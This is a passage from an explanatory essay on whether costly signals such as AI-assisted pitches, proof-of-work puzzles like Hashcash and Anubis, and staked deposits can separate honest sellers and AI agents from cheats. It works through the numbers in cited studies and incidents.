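where a is the sender's effort, e_n is the sender's expertise and e_g is the boost the sender gets from AI. Without AI, the e_g term drops out. The receiver sees only s and wants to know e_n.

Leaving out noise, suppose an expert's pitch scores 6 without AI and a novice's scores 4. If AI adds 1 to the expert's score and 3 to the novice's, both score 7 and the receiver can't tell them apart. If it adds 3 to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, the scores are 9 and 5, which are easier to tell apart than 6 and 4.

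Cowgill and colleagues measure this pattern by the covariance between expertise and the AI boost, which is positive when experts gain more. A covariance slightly above zero isn't enough to help the receiver, because people with the same expertise get different boosts and the receiver can't tell these apart from differences in expertise. In one of their illustrations, expertise and noise each have a variance of 1 and the AI boost has a variance of 2. Their formula then implies that AI makes the receiver more accurate only if the covariance is above about 0.62, a correlation of about 0.44.

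They tested the idea in 2023 with 343 senders and 801 receivers recruited online. Senders wrote job applications or pitches for new businesses, both in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't. They wrote each pitch without ChatGPT and could then rewrite it with ChatGPT. Receivers with experience in the field knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT and estimated the chance that each sender was an expert.

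On average, ChatGPT made the pitches better and more alike, and it increased receivers' errors by 4% to 9%. The increase was clear in the percentage figures and in receivers' uncertainty, but the average squared error hardly changed. Receivers offered about $2 more per pitch for costlier evidence, such as a background check. The covariance was slightly negative, at −0.012, though the evidence that it differed from zero was weak (p = 0.072).

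The covariance was −0.034 for senders from English-speaking countries and +0.056 for the others. On one measure, ChatGPT increased receivers' errors by roughly a sixth for senders from English-speaking countries and reduced them by a similar amount for the rest. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts with limited English know the terms of their own field, so they can guide and correct ChatGPT, while novices with limited English can't. However, pitches from non-English-speaking countries improved less, which doesn't fit their model's prediction that pitches improve more where experts gain more.

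In *Does AI Cheapen Talk? (Bo Cowgill Pt. 1)*, an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, Cowgill suggested another reason why AI so often helps weaker candidates more. Many tests have a maximum score that good candidates nearly reach without help, so AI can raise only the others' scores by much. A harder test, on which good candidates could still improve, might let AI reveal the best ones. This resembles the archive's remedy of asking for more units of a puzzle. But extra units require more work from every seller, whereas a harder test helps only if better candidates find the extra difficulty easier to handle.

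The covariance corresponds to the price ratio k_T / k_D in the archive's condition. When AI helps novices more, it lowers the signal's cost most for the senders the receiver wants to keep out, so the ratio rises. The ratio falls when AI helps experts more.

### From job applicants to agents

Employers on Freelancer.com started discounting proposals within months, and buyers' agents may adjust as quickly if their operators watch results. The employers then turned to past reviews, which are useful because they stay with the worker. Agents would find this harder to copy, because a seller's agent can drop a bad record by changing its name. Cui and colleagues also warn that relying on reviews favours established workers over newcomers.

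The job studies also concern ability rather than honesty. Freelancer.com handles the payments and offers to settle disputes, so a worker can't take an advance and disappear, as the archive's dishonest seller does. A careful application was evidence of a careful worker because applying took the same kind of attention as doing the job. A burn never had such a connection with transcription, so only its cost can make it informative.

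That cost is a price, whereas writing used to take the worker's own time. At most, AI let careless applicants write as well as careful ones with almost no effort. Cheap computing can go further and make a signal far cheaper for a cheat than for an honest seller, so that the cheat can send the stronger one. Cowgill and colleagues' model allows a similar reversal, though they think it unlikely in practice. In that case, AI improves novices' pitches so much that receivers can recognise experts by their worse ones. The archive couldn't likewise treat an 80,000-unit burn as a warning, because a rich cheat that learned of the rule would burn 800 units like everyone else.

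## Has proof-of-work kept unwanted machines out?

The archive's puzzle is imaginary, but people have tried to keep out unwanted machines with real puzzles. Computer scientists proposed them against junk email in the 1990s, and since 2025 website owners have used them against crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. In both cases, the unwanted party could get computing for much less money than an ordinary user. When that happens, giving everyone the same puzzle no longer separates honest sellers from cheats.

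### How a hash puzzle works

Most of these puzzles use a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 64 digits, each with 16 possible values (0 to 9 and a to f). Changing one character of the text gives a very different hash. Nobody knows a much better way to find a text whose hash begins with several zeros than trying one text after another.

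A website can use this to make visitors' computers do some work:

1. The server sends the visitor's computer a challenge, which is a string of characters.
2. The computer adds a number, called a nonce, to the end of the challenge and hashes the result.
3. If the hash doesn't begin with enough zeros, the computer changes the nonce and tries again.
4. When a nonce works, the computer sends it back, and the server hashes the challenge and nonce once to check.

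Suppose the server requires four zeros. Each digit is zero one time in 16, so a try succeeds one time in 16⁴ = 65,536. The visitor's computer therefore needs 65,536 tries on average, while the server needs only one to check the result. A fifth zero multiplies the computer's work by 16 and leaves the server's unchanged. By chance, about 37% of visitors will need more than the average number of tries, and about 5% will need more than three times the average.

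### Puzzles as postage

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, wanted to deter junk email without charging friends to write to each other. They proposed that the sender's computer spend perhaps ten seconds on a calculation that the recipient's computer could check in a hundredth of a second. The calculation depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a sender can't reuse the answer for someone else. They also required that a thousand calculations take about a thousand times as long as one.

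The proposal was meant to make mainly strangers do this work. Recipients would keep a list of regular correspondents and accept their mail without a calculation. For welcome bulk mail, such as a call for papers, the authority in charge of the system would use a secret shortcut and charge the sender a fee.

Adam Back came up with Hashcash in 1997 without having heard of their proposal. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes how the sender starts from a text that includes the recipient's address and searches for a hash that begins with zeros. No server has to issue a challenge and no authority has to hold a secret. The recipient keeps a list of used solutions and rejects repeats. Back pointed out that an attacker could still spend a year computing solutions that were all valid on the same day, then use them to overload the recipient.

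### Why the puzzles didn't stop spam

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to deter spammers. A spammer's computer cost no more than $1 a day to run, and a spammer with 100 of them would want to earn another $1 a day from each. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per message, so a computer would bring in that $2 by sending 2,000 messages a day. To limit it to 2,000 messages, each puzzle has to take 86,400 / 2,000 = 43.2 seconds. Laurie and Clayton estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists.

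That limit is 33 times what the average computer sends, but differences in computer speed reduce the margin to about 8 times. Spammers would buy fast machines while other people used whatever they had, and even the puzzles of the time that varied least in speed between machines ran four times faster on some than on others.

Laurie and Clayton thought it more realistic that spammers would use other people's computers, which they had already begun to take over with viruses. If spammers controlled a million machines, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate mail would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, about four times the legitimate average. Each puzzle would then have to take 346 seconds.

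Many legitimate users send far more mail than average. Laurie and Clayton studied one weekday's mail from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. A limit of eight times the average would have blocked some of the mail from 0.62% of them, and a limit of four times would have affected 1.56%. On an hourly count, the puzzles would have hindered 5% or 13% of users, because many people turn on their computers shortly before they write email. Laurie and Clayton concluded that a workable scheme would need a gap of "many orders of magnitude" between what legitimate senders do and what spammers can do.

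Spammers with stolen machines could beat the puzzles because they paid nothing for computing, while a small business had one computer and 24 hours in the day. This happened even though the value of a legitimate message to its sender (V, in the archive's terms) was probably well above the spammer's gain from a message (g). Spam earned at most a tenth of a cent per message, and many legitimate messages must be worth more than that to their senders.

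Back objected that the calculation left out schemes that require work only for a first contact, similar to what Dwork and Naor had suggested. In *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004), Laurie answered that he and Clayton had set out to assess proof-of-work alone, and that such schemes might change the numbers but brought many complications. In the 2018 mailing-list thread *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton wrote that readers who thought his paper with Laurie was mainly about stolen computers had misunderstood it. It was about the belief that proof-of-work can distinguish good senders from bad ones.

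### Different puzzles for different senders

Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, accept that giving every sender an equally hard puzzle fails, and propose that the difficulty depend on the sender's record. In the simpler of their two versions, a new sender's first 14 messages require 350 seconds of work each. If a spam filter flags none of them, the work drops to 10 seconds per message. One flagged message brings back the 350 seconds for the next 14. In their simulation, with a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail, a spammer spends about 349 seconds per message and a legitimate sender about 52.

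The second figure is easy to check. A legitimate sender gets the harder puzzle only if the filter flagged at least one of the last 14 messages, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or 13%. The average is then 0.13 × 350 + 0.87 × 10, or about 55 seconds.

By the same formula, the scheme works even if the filter misses most spam. If it caught only 20%, at least one of a spammer's last 14 messages would still be flagged 96% of the time, and spammers would average 335 seconds. Flagging mail wrongly does more harm than missing spam. If the filter flagged 5% of legitimate mail, honest senders would average 184 seconds.

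So the filter distinguishes spammers from other senders, and the puzzle delays messages from senders the filter flags as likely spammers. When the filter makes a mistake, delaying a message does less harm than deleting it. A newcomer's first 14 messages also take 82 minutes of computing, and a spammer that changes its address has to do this work again, as with the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model.

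The archive could give easy puzzles to sellers with good records in the same way, but this would help the archive less. A filter gets many chances to catch a spammer, who has to send many messages, whereas a dishonest seller needs to cheat only once and can do so before it has any record. The puzzle for new sellers would therefore still have to cost $8 to solve.

### Anubis and the AI crawlers

Hashcash never caught on for email, but the idea returned in 2025 in a program called Anubis. Iaso wrote it because crawlers were overloading a server that held computer code. In *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, Iaso says that most AI crawlers ignore the standard file listing the pages a site doesn't want crawled, and that some follow the same link several times within a second.

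Anubis sits between a website and its visitors. It sends a hash puzzle to any visitor whose software identifies itself with the word "Mozilla", which includes nearly all browsers and the many crawlers that pose as them. A visitor that solves the puzzle gets a signed token that lets it in for a week.

Iaso gives two reasons why this should work. The first, from Back, is that proof-of-work makes flooding a server with requests take more computation. The second is that most crawlers can't run JavaScript, the language the puzzle is written in, and most of the rest lack the modern browser features it needs. Anubis lets in any crawler that solves the puzzle because, Iaso writes, it is by then "functionally a browser". The JavaScript requirement also locks out people who use text-only browsers or have turned JavaScript off, a trade-off Iaso was unhappy about.

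Slashdot reported in March 2025 that only about 3.2% of requests to a code server at GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, got past the proof-of-work puzzle. Some of the other requests probably came from people who gave up or whose browsers couldn't run the puzzle, but the load on the server must have fallen a great deal.

The security researcher Tavis Ormandy took up Iaso's first explanation in August 2025, after Anubis blocked his access to the Linux kernel's mailing-list archive. Ormandy, in *Anubis*, calculates what it would cost a crawler to get into every protected site. He used the 11,508 stars that people had given the project on GitHub as a stand-in for the number of sites. By default, each site required four zeros, or about 2¹⁶ hashes. The smallest virtual machine that Google rents out, which is free to use, computed about 2²¹ hashes a second. The total time is

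11,508 × 2¹⁶ / 2²¹ = 360 seconds.

Six minutes of free computing would therefore be enough to get a week's access to all of them. Ormandy argued that the puzzle holds up people with weak machines rather than AI companies, which have data centres full of computers.

Ryabitsev, an administrator of kernel.org, which hosts the Linux kernel's source code, had earlier announced that the site would start using these puzzles. A reader with this problem replied that a phone managed about 1,200 hashes a second, then slowed down and gave up. The table compares that speed with that of Ormandy's virtual machine.

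| Zeros required | Average number of hashes | Free virtual machine | Phone at 1,200 hashes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.03 seconds | 55 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 0.5 seconds | 15 minutes |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 8 seconds | 3.9 hours |

The virtual machine is about 1,750 times as fast as the phone. Most phones are surely quicker than this one, and part of the difference comes from running the puzzle in a browser. Still, a website can't set a puzzle that is expensive for a crawler's operator but tolerable for every reader.

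In the same month, Codeberg, a Berlin organisation that hosts free software projects, said that AI crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles. According to Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense*, the puzzles had kept the crawlers out until then, and the site became very slow once they got through. Some of the crawlers came from Huawei's networks. The kernel.org administrator, posting as Ryabitsev-Prime, also reported evidence that bots were solving puzzles with five zeros, and added that six would leave the site usable only for "extremely patient people".

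### Cost or effort?

Ormandy's calculation assumes that a crawler keeps each token for the full week. A crawler that threw its tokens away would have to solve a puzzle for every page. Iaso doesn't say how many crawlers do this, but it would hardly matter, because the free machine could solve the puzzles for a million pages in 31,250 seconds, which is less than nine hours.

Making the puzzle expensive would not work, because human readers would have to wait too long. If a machine like Ormandy's cost one cent an hour, a puzzle that cost a crawler one cent would take an hour on a reader's equally fast computer and 73 days on the phone.

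In November, however, three months after Codeberg's statement, Brucker (2025) reported in *More attacks by dump AI-bots* that Anubis was greatly reducing the load on servers under attack. Since the computing cost almost nothing, something else must have been the obstacle, and Iaso's second explanation fits. A crawler that only downloads pages never runs the script, so it never starts the work.

Many crawlers seem to run with little supervision. *Thank you, AI* (2026), by the owner of a small server, describes bots that kept requesting a service that no longer existed. They received millions of "not found" replies, and the log of these requests eventually filled the server's disk. An operator who overlooks millions of failed requests won't notice a proof-of-work puzzle either.

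Harder puzzles should keep out more crawlers if the amount of computation deters them, but an easy puzzle should work about as well as a hard one if crawlers simply aren't set up to run the script. One person who replied to Ryabitsev's announcement took the second view and said that a site might as well require a single zero. According to the forum thread *Fighting bad bots*, administrators of the Haiku operating system cut the requirement to four zeros after people with weaker computers complained, partly to see whether that would still block bots. The reports from Codeberg and kernel.org also support the second explanation, because the amount of work didn't keep crawlers out once they could run the script.

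An operator pays to adapt a crawler once and can then use it everywhere. Suppose it takes $1,000 of a programmer's time to make a crawler solve these puzzles. Few operators would spend that to reach one site, but spread over 11,508 sites it comes to about 9 cents each. The puzzle therefore gets weaker as it becomes popular, and Brucker expected operators to adapt their crawlers once enough sites had adopted it. A site that only wants to make operators adapt their crawlers doesn't need hashing. SourceHut, another code host, evaluated Anubis and then chose a tool that doesn't use JavaScript puzzles, as Andy (2025) noted in *Anubis for Debian Server?*.

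So Anubis seems to have blocked mainly crawlers whose operators hadn't bothered to adapt. That helped websites because those operators were sending much of the traffic. The archive would gain nothing from such a filter, since any seller that wants the advance will run whatever script the archive requires.

### When the attacker has to try more often

Puzzles work better when a cheat needs many more tries than an honest user. Suppose a trustworthy party has to solve m_T puzzles to get what it wants and a dishonest one has to solve m_D. The limit on how much more the trustworthy party can pay for computing then becomes

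k_T / k_D ≤ (V / g) × (m_D / m_T).

In the archive's market, both kinds of seller need the buyer to accept them once, so the last factor is 1 and the limit is still 2.5. If cheats had to solve 40 times as many puzzles, the limit would be 100, and the puzzle would work even against the cheat that pays a hundredth of the honest price.

Passwords show how large this factor can get. If a website stores passwords in a form that takes a tenth of a second to check, the owner of an account never notices the delay. A thief who has stolen the stored data and has to make 100 million guesses to find the password needs 116 days of computing. Even on a machine 100 times as fast, the thief needs more than a day for each password.

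Laurie and Clayton put the response rate to spam at about 0.003%, or one sale for every 33,000 messages. If proof-of-work took 43 seconds per message, each sale would require more than two weeks of computing on one machine, but a spammer with a million stolen machines could easily do that much work.

Crawlers also request far more pages than readers do, but Anubis makes little use of this difference, because a week's token takes the same work to get whether its holder requests one page or a million. A site could let visitors see the first hundred pages freely and then require a puzzle for each further page. A crawler could then pose as thousands of visitors who each read a hundred pages, so the site would also need to require work or payment for each new identity.

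### Memory-hard puzzles

Another way to make puzzles fairer is to reduce the difference in solving time between fast and slow machines. Laurie and Clayton mention that work taking 10 seconds on a fast desktop computer of their day could take an hour or more on a handheld one. Memory speeds differ much less than processor speeds, so a puzzle that requires many reads from a large memory narrows the gap. Dwork and Naor, with Andrew Goldberg, designed such puzzles in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*. These took only about four times as long on a television set-top box as on a workstation with 13 times the clock speed.

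This matters more for SHA-256 than for most functions, because Bitcoin has made specialised SHA-256 hardware common. The reader who told Ryabitsev that one zero would be enough had built a rival to Anubis. It used scrypt, a memory-hard hash function, to make the work as burdensome as possible for crawlers even after their operators adapted.

If honest sellers had the slower machines and a machine's time cost the same at any speed, a factor of four would still exceed the archive's limit of 2.5. Memory-hard puzzles also do nothing to stop a cheat from using many machines or stolen ones. Back similarly thought that puzzles that several computers can't work on together gave little extra protection, because an attacker with many computers can give each one a different puzzle.

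### What Bitcoin's puzzles are for

Bitcoin adapted Hashcash for a purpose that suits it better, deciding which computer adds the next entries to a ledger. According to the glossary of Blockstream, a Bitcoin company, a miner (a computer competing to add entries) has to find a hash that meets a target, such as a certain number of leading zeros, before others will accept its block of entries.

The puzzles give miners influence over the ledger according to their computing power. They don't show that a miner is honest, so Bitcoin depends on honest miners having most of that power. Gupta and colleagues note that designers of such systems often assume that an attacker controls less than a third or a quarter of the relevant resource.

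Cheaper computing doesn't threaten this arrangement, because a miner's influence depends on its share of the total computing power. If every miner's costs fall by half and all of them compute twice as much, each has the same influence as before, and Bitcoin makes the puzzle harder to keep blocks from arriving too quickly. Mining is still expensive. Gupta and colleagues cite an estimate that in May 2020 Bitcoin was using about 58 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly as much as Bangladesh.

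Back suggested a similar use for web servers under attack. A server could require puzzles only when overloaded and make them harder as the load grew, so that users got connections roughly in proportion to their computing power. He acknowledged that this favours people with fast processors. But the server only has to stop one attacker from taking every connection, so it can serve some attackers along with everyone else.

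## Does a staked deposit separate honest agents from dishonest ones?

A burn or a puzzle costs an honest seller as much as it costs a cheat with the same machines. A staked deposit can cost a cheat much more, because an honest seller gets its money back and a cheat may not. Like the signals in the models of Zahavi's critics, the deposit relies on the cost of cheating, but it works only if somebody can find out which sellers cheated.

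### From deposit to verdict

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) sets out one such scheme for AI agents. In its example, a provider promises that its agent will send email to only one address. The scheme then runs as follows:

1. The provider registers the promise in a form that a program can check, and deposits money in an escrow, which holds it under fixed rules.
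2. Software records what the agent does. The provider publishes hashes of the record on a blockchain, so any later change to the record would show.
3. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a challenge and puts up a bond. The escrow sets aside the amount of the claim.
4. The provider gives the record to a verifier, which compares it with the published hashes and checks whether the agent kept the promise.
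5. If the agent wrote to anyone else, the escrow pays the user. Otherwise the money goes back into the provider's reserve.

A program can judge a list of addresses correctly almost every time, but it would be much harder to judge whether an agent kept a promise to transcribe old records carefully.

Unlike spent compute, a slashed deposit can compensate the victim. But a user who could receive that money has a reason to accuse honest agents, which is presumably why challengers have to post a bond. An operator that has cheated someone could also recover part of its own deposit by having an accomplice file a claim before the victim does.

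### What each seller pays

Suppose the archive now pays $50 in advance for a bigger batch, and the job is still worth V = $20 to a trustworthy seller. No equal burn can separate trustworthy sellers from dishonest ones, because g is now $50, which exceeds V.

The archive asks for a deposit of S dollars instead. Let p be the chance that a seller that cheats loses the deposit, and f the chance that an honest seller wrongly loses it. Let r be the cost of having a dollar tied up until the archive returns it. If a cheat keeps the advance even when the judge catches it, the average costs of the signal are

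c_T = (f + r)S and c_D = (p + r)S.

If money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, locking up a deposit for a week costs about 0.1% of its value, so r is about 0.001 and has little effect. Cheating is then no longer profitable once pS, the expected loss from being caught, is at least g, the gain from cheating.

With p = 0.5 and f = 0.01, the archive needs a deposit of $50 / 0.5 = $100. A cheat takes the $50 advance and loses $50 of the deposit on average. An honest seller has a 1% chance of losing the $100, an expected loss of $1.00, and pays about $0.10 for the tied-up money. The deposit therefore costs the honest seller about $1.10, leaving it about $18.90 from the job.

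The archive could ask for much more than $100. An honest seller will accept any deposit that costs it no more than $20, which here allows deposits of up to about $1,800. A larger deposit protects the archive if it overestimates p, the chance that the judge catches a cheat. If the archive guessed that p was one half and it was really one in ten, a $500 deposit would still deter cheating and would cost an honest seller $5.50.

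A published formula for a sufficient deposit has the same structure. Barbaccia, Vhaduri and Dibbo (2026), in *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies*, propose a network that pays computers for AI work in place of hash puzzles. A computer in this network can cheat by doing less computing than it claims. Honest work is its best choice if

S ≥ (computing cost saved − reward lost) / (share slashed × p).

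Validators give poor work a lower score, which reduces the reward. If cheating saves $6 on computing but loses $1 of reward, and the network catches a quarter of cheaters and slashes half of their deposit, then the deposit S must be at least ($6 − $1) / (0.25 × 0.5) = $40. If the lost reward is as large as the saving, no deposit is needed.

Barbaccia and colleagues assume that nobody ever successfully challenges honest work, so f is zero. If honest computers sometimes lose their deposits, p in the formula becomes p − f, because only the extra risk of losing the deposit discourages cheating. With f = 0.05, the required deposit rises from $40 to $50. As f approaches p, it grows without limit.

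### When the judge can't tell them apart

If the judge decides by tossing a coin, p and f are both 0.5, and a $100 deposit costs every seller $50 on average, honest or not. Each seller loses either $100 or nothing, at random. Like an equal burn, a deposit of any size can't separate these sellers.

In general, some deposit works only if

(f + r) / (p + r) ≤ V / g.

This is the earlier condition on computing prices, k_T / k_D ≤ V / g, with the judge's error rates replacing the prices. If r is small, the chance of wrongly slashing an honest seller must be at most 20 / 50 = 0.4 times the chance of catching a cheat.

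Fallible judges can miss that standard, even though it may look easy. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which people, language models and ordinary programs check the reasoning of AI models. In its calculations, a human judge errs 30% of the time. Suppose such judges examine every job for the archive and the majority decides. The table leaves out the small cost of tied-up money.

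| Number of judges | Cheats they catch (p) | Honest sellers they slash (f) | Smallest deposit that deters | Average cost to an honest seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | $71 | $21.43 |
| 3 | 78% | 22% | $64 | $13.78 |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | $60 | $9.74 |

With a single judge, honest sellers would lose more than the $20 the job is worth to them, so they would stay away. Three judges are enough, but only if they make their mistakes independently. Three copies of one language model may all make the same mistake and do no better than one. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes a market that gives agents more economic freedom as they pass harder tests. Its juries would have at least three models of different designs, and the market would replace any model that came to agree too closely with the rest.

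The $1.10 cost in the example is for one job worth $20. If the seller earned $1 on each of many batches, with $50 of the archive's money at risk every time, the same 1% error rate would cost it $1 per batch, its whole profit. Judging fewer batches wouldn't help, because it would reduce the risk to cheats and honest sellers in the same proportion.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, prove a version of this result for a market in which people sell inference on their own graphics cards. A worker can cheat by running a smaller model than the buyer paid for, and checking an answer costs about as much as producing it. The market therefore re-runs only a few jobs, and a random number published after delivery determines which ones. Cheating doesn't pay if

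chance of an audit × chance that an audit detects cheating × money at stake ≥ g.

More frequent audits make cheating riskier, but they also expose honest workers to more false accusations. Lin and Zhang assume that an honest worker will accept losing 1% of its income to such errors, and that a cheat saves the full price of a job. On these assumptions, audits that detect 90% of cheating can deter cheats and keep honest workers only if they wrongly flag at most 0.9% of the honest jobs they examine. If they wrongly flag 0.1%, the highest workable audit frequency is nine times the lowest.

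It is uncertain whether real audits meet that standard, because two honest runs of the same model can give different answers on different hardware. Lin and Zhang sent 16 requests to an existing network with deliberate randomness turned off, and each of the two models gave identical answers every time. They note that the sample is too small to estimate an error rate, and all the machines had the same hardware label.

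### Sunk costs and tied hands

The difference between a burn and a deposit resembles one that James Fearon drew in 1997, in the study of threats between governments, between signals that sink costs and signals that tie hands. A government that mobilises troops has spent the money whatever it does next. Voters punish a leader who makes a public commitment only if the leader backs down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely than sinking costs does.

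A $100 deposit that is still locked stops a seller from stealing a later $50 advance, but an old burn doesn't. The seller would gain $50 by stealing the advance, but it would lose $50 of its deposit on average and $20 in future business from the archive. The archive could raise the advance to nearly $70 before the seller was tempted.

Unlike a sunk cost, a tied-hands signal depends on third parties. The archive can check a burn itself in a moment, but a deposit convinces the archive only if it expects a judge to rule correctly and whoever holds the money to obey the ruling. An honest seller needs the same confidence, because it relies on them to return its $100.

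### Deposits and budgets

Tying up $100 for a week costs an operator with a billion dollars almost nothing, but forfeiting it costs any operator $100, rich or poor. So, as with a burn, a large budget doesn't make theft profitable. The deposit therefore has to grow with what the agent could gain by cheating, not with its operator's wealth. Even a million-dollar deposit is only evidence of wealth if no judge would ever slash it.

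Deposits in money also avoid the problem of cheap computing. A rich cheat may pay a hundredth of what an honest seller pays for a unit of computing, but it can't buy dollars at a discount. Stolen money is a partial exception, because a thief that has trouble spending it elsewhere loses less by forfeiting it.

The deposit should be compared with everything the agent could take while that deposit is its only security. Suppose a seller shows the same $100 deposit to ten buyers, each of whom pays $50 in advance. If it cheats all ten, the chance that every judge misses it is about one in a thousand, but it loses only $100 when caught and takes $500. To deter it, the deposit would have to be about $500. Gatta and colleagues deal with this by making the stake a fixed share of the business an agent handles. Baxi instead limits the total penalties that an agent's current contracts could trigger, with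 a higher limit for agents that have passed harder tests.

### Bonds paid in computing

Baxi suggests that agents could deposit computing instead of money, such as hours on graphics processors or inference credits. An agent would forfeit this compute bond if it broke a contract or failed a later test. The idea might suit an agent whose operator has machines but little cash, and the victim of a breach could use the forfeited computing. Baxi leaves the detailed design to future work.

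A compute bond brings back the difference in prices, though in a milder form. Leaving out the tied-up cost, the limit on the ratio of honest sellers' computing price to cheats' becomes

k_T / k_D ≤ (V / g) × (p / f).

With a $50 advance, V / g is 0.4, so burning compute would separate the sellers only if honest ones paid less than half as much for it as cheats. With p = 0.5 and f = 0.01, a compute bond works even if honest sellers pay up to 20 times as much as cheats, because honest sellers rarely lose the bond. A cheat could still defeat the bond if it paid a hundredth of the honest price for compute, or if its machines would otherwise be idle.

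Falling compute prices reduce the value of a bond measured in computing hours, as they do with a burn. The market could again fix the amount in dollars, but it would have to keep adding hours to the bond while the agent was working.

### The cost of tied-up money

The archive can check a transcription within a week, so its deposits cost honest sellers little. Cheating by an agent that manages someone's savings could stay hidden for years, so its deposit has to stay locked much longer. The table gives the smallest deposit that deters cheating for longer lock periods, with the same p and f and assuming that tying up money costs 5% a year. Honest and dishonest sellers both pay that cost.

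| Time the deposit stays locked | Smallest deposit that deters | Average cost to an honest seller | Does it work if V = $20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $100 | $1.10 | yes |
| 1 year | $91 | $5.45 | yes |
| 5 years | $67 | $17.33 | yes |
| 10 years | $50 | $25.50 | no |

The limit on the lockup is a little over six years. By then, most of an honest seller's cost is the return it could have earned on the locked money. A cheat gives up the same return, so the deposit works almost like burning the money.

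Gatta and colleagues combine the cost of starting again with reputation. In the simplest version of their model, an agent's reputation hardly changes unless it cheats. With the settings from their simulations scaled up to dollars, the agent handles $100 of other people's money each period and earns a $6 fee. It could steal $70, pay $5 to start again, and continue with 1% of its former business. It values each period's income 10% less than the previous period's, so honest work is worth 6 / 0.1 = $60 to it. Stealing is worth $70 − $5, plus about $0.50 from the remaining business, or about $65.50 in total, so the agent steals.

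If the agent must lock up $10 at a cost of 3% per period, honest work is worth (6 − 0.3) / 0.1 = $57, and stealing brings $55.50, which is $10 less than before. A deposit one seventh the size of the theft is enough to make honest work more profitable, because a thief also loses the business that its reputation would have brought. The model assumes that a cheat always loses its stake and an honest agent never does. Real judges make mistakes, so the stake would have to be larger in practice.

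The same $10 stake lowers the value of honest work by $3, and Gatta and colleagues find that this side effect can outweigh the deterrent. Suppose an agent discounts future income by only 2.5% per period, and tied-up money costs 5%. Each extra dollar of stake then costs the agent 0.05 / 0.025 = $2 over time if it stays honest, but only about $1 if it steals now, so a bigger stake makes stealing relatively more attractive. This makes little practical difference, because an agent this patient values its honest fees at about $240 and wouldn't give them up to steal $70. Gatta and colleagues prove that, when reputation changes very slowly, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as the stake costs less than the agent's fee. They leave open what happens if it costs more.

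They also find that a larger stake never increases honest agents' effort and may reduce it. Good work improves an agent's reputation and brings it more business, but more business requires a larger stake, which leaves less profit. They therefore advise markets to set the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

They also suggest paying interest on stakes or accepting assets that have few other uses. Interest seems safer, because assets with few other uses are cheap to lock up but may also be cheap to lose.

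Some honest agents can't raise a deposit, so Lin and Zhang propose holding back each worker's earnings for seven days as the deposit. After a week, a worker that does 200 jobs a day has pay for 1,400 jobs at stake, while cheating on one job saves at most the price of that job. Re-running about one job every three days is enough to deter cheating, even with a safety margin of two. A new worker has no earnings to lose, so the market always audits its first job, asks for a deposit of about a ninth of one payment, and re-runs about 16 jobs before a full week's earnings have built up.

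This method works because each job is small compared with the money already held back and the worker gets nothing in advance. The archive couldn't use it for its $50 job, because a cheat that takes $50 on its first day has no earnings to lose.

### Paying judges and bribing them

Judges may be careless or take bribes from the cheat, so Huang and colleagues put judges' money at risk too. A human judge in their system gains 6 units for a correct vote and may lose 8 for a wrong one. The chance of losing them is higher for a judge who has often been wrong before. When that chance is at its maximum of one half, an honest judge who errs 30% of the time still gains an average of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 units per vote, while a judge who always votes wrongly loses an average of 0.5 × 8 = 4.

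A judge that takes bribes can vote honestly in most cases and lie only in the one that pays. That lie costs it 3 + 4 = 7 units. If a unit is a dollar, a seller about to lose a $100 deposit could offer $10 to each of three judges on a panel of five, and all four would be better off. Raising the deposit to deter theft also raises what a cheat will pay for a favourable verdict, so the judges need to have more at stake too.

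Huang and colleagues keep their judges anonymous, which makes them harder to bribe, and have them commit to their votes before anyone can see them. But if the only evidence of a correct vote is how the other judges voted, a bribed majority will still collect the rewards while the honest minority loses its stakes. Huang and colleagues claim that their system gives correct results with up to 30% malicious participants, so the judges need to come from more than one operator.

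*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed Ethereum standard for a council of agents that votes in a similar way, with staking incentives. It also reports that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents had reached their final form.

Lin and Zhang expect one company to run the market at first, including the audits. It would publish a rule for choosing which jobs to audit, based on a random number that nobody knows until the work is done. Anyone could then check that the company wasn't singling out workers it dislikes or sparing its friends. Outsiders would still have to trust its verdicts until independent auditors took over.

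### Slashing in blockchains

Blockchains have the most developed theory of slashing, which means taking some or all of a deposit as a penalty. Ethereum has relied on staked deposits since it stopped using proof-of-work in September 2022. Its validators, the participants who vote on its ledger, lock up currency, and only those who break the rules are slashed. Under normal conditions, the main ongoing cost of security is having that money tied up, whereas Bitcoin's miners pay for electricity whether or not anyone is attacking.

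In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) ask whether such penalties can single out the attacker. They consider an attack that makes a ledger contradict itself, so that someone can spend the same money twice. After a successful attack on Bitcoin, the currency might lose value, or users might switch to a different hash function and make the existing mining machines worthless. Either would hurt honest owners of the currency or the machines as well as the attacker, an outcome Budish and colleagues call "scorched earth". They want a ledger on which every attack is expensive for the attacker and harms no one else.

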